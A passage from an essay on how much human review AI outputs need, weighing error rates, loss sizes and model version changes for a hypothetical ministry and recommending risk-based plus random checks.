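Nine times as many changes went through without a human reviewer, but the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat. Engineers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. A critic of routine review could reasonably question what the earlier reviews had achieved.

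The company was still checking changes, however. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and people commented on more changes than before, though on a smaller share of the total. He and colleagues also warn that counting reversals misses many defects, including code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Their figures support handing much of the reading to machines while people concentrate on part of it, but they don't show what would happen if people read nothing.

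Scientific journals face the same problem of volume. Kostakos (2026) says in *Ignore the Writing* that one person can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing round. Reviewers used to treat clear, thorough prose as a sign of careful work, but it no longer separates good papers from bad. He expects AI systems to eventually write and review the papers. Admitting that nobody has read a document may be better than nominal review, because a signature from someone who only skimmed it misleads the reader.

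### The case for keeping it

Rare, large losses are the strongest reason to keep reviewing. Review was worth as much with $100,000 errors at a 0.1% error rate as with $1,000 errors at a 10% rate. People also tend to give better models more important work. A ministry that used its old tool to summarise newspapers may let the new one advise on moving deposits, so the loss per error (*L*) can rise as fast as the error rate (*e*) falls.

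Another reason is that a track record can go out of date. Lijo calculates that an office needs 352 checked drafts in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that a tool errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts. At 20 drafts a week, that takes more than four months. While He and colleagues were collecting their data, new versions of the Claude models available to the company's engineers came out in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. By the time the ministry finished its record of one version, the next version or the one after would already have replaced it.

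An old record still has some value, because a new version is usually better on average. But the new version can still be worse in one category, as with the countries that have several exchange rates. The ministry can save the cases it has checked and rerun them on each new version, which takes hours instead of months. That works for claims it can compare with a document, but not for old forecasts whose outcomes may be in the new version's training data.

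Accountability is a common argument for review, but an official who had seen many signatures on unread reports might give it less weight than its supporters do. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that if a person must answer for an output, having another AI verify it only creates another output to verify, until the chain ends with a human. But a person can answer for a process without inspecting every product. The head of a water company is responsible for how often the company tests the supply, but doesn't test every glass. Spatola similarly warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment". Accountability requires a named person who decides how much checking is enough and can stop the tool, which is a different job from approving 20,000 judgements.

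Reviewers also keep their skills in use, though the colonoscopy study suggests that occasionally working unaided may do more to maintain those skills than reading finished drafts.

### Checking fewer outputs, and choosing them well

Between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing, the ministry can check the outputs that are most likely to be wrong, plus a few at random. Its newer tool makes 100 errors in 20,000 judgements a year, 80 of them among the 400 about countries with several exchange rates. With the same reviewer as before and $1,000 errors, the formula gives:

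| | Review everything | Review the 400 | Review the 400 and 300 random others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 70 | 56 | 56 |
| Right outputs rejected | 995 | 16 | 31 |
| Value over the year | −$229,000 | $50,800 | $46,500 |

The 400 risky judgements contain so many errors that checking them is worth $127 each. The 300 random checks find almost no errors and cost about $4,300, mostly because reviewers reject correct judgements, which could be prevented by having a colleague confirm each rejection. But the ministry learns from these checks whether the tool is still as good as expected on the 19,600 judgements that nobody would otherwise read.

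Choosing judgements by risk also helps a reviewer stay vigilant, because errors are no longer rare in what she reads. If she reads all 20,000 judgements, she finds an error in one out of 200. In the combined batch of 700, more than one in nine is wrong. The ministry should mix the random judgements in with the risky ones without marking them, or she may relax when she sees one that is supposed to be safe.

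How much review a tool needs depends on whether its errors can be identified in advance, which can't be judged from accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An office choosing between two tools should therefore ask how many outputs its staff would have to review with each.

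Keeping some routine review protects the ministry when its risk scores are worse than it believed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the simulation of American food benefits, compared an AI that flagged all detectable errors with one that flagged 60% of them. With the weaker AI, four fewer jurisdictions reached the target error rate if people reviewed only flagged cases, and two fewer if people also reviewed some of the other cases. These figures depend on an assumption about how well people correct errors, so they illustrate the logic and aren't a forecast.

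The plan leaves 20 errors among the low-risk judgements, and if one of them could cost $1 million, the table's last row is of very little use. The ministry should therefore choose which outputs to review by the likely size of the loss as well as the chance of error, and have someone check every judgement that could move a large sum or put a person in danger, however good the tool is. If an error would cost $100,000, even a one-in-1,000 chance of it is well above the break-even point.

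The random checks are also slow to reveal a change. If the error rate among the other judgements rose to 2.1%, the point at which reviewing them all would become worthwhile, the reviewer would still have about a one in three chance of finding no errors in a quarter's 75 checks. She would almost certainly find at least one in a year's 300. It makes sense to do more random checks in the weeks after the vendor changes the model, and fewer once several months have passed without surprises.

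When a random check turns up an error, the ministry should find out why the tool made it, search the unread judgements for others with the same cause, and add that kind of judgement to those the reviewer always sees. Each of these steps is more useful than correcting the one judgement.
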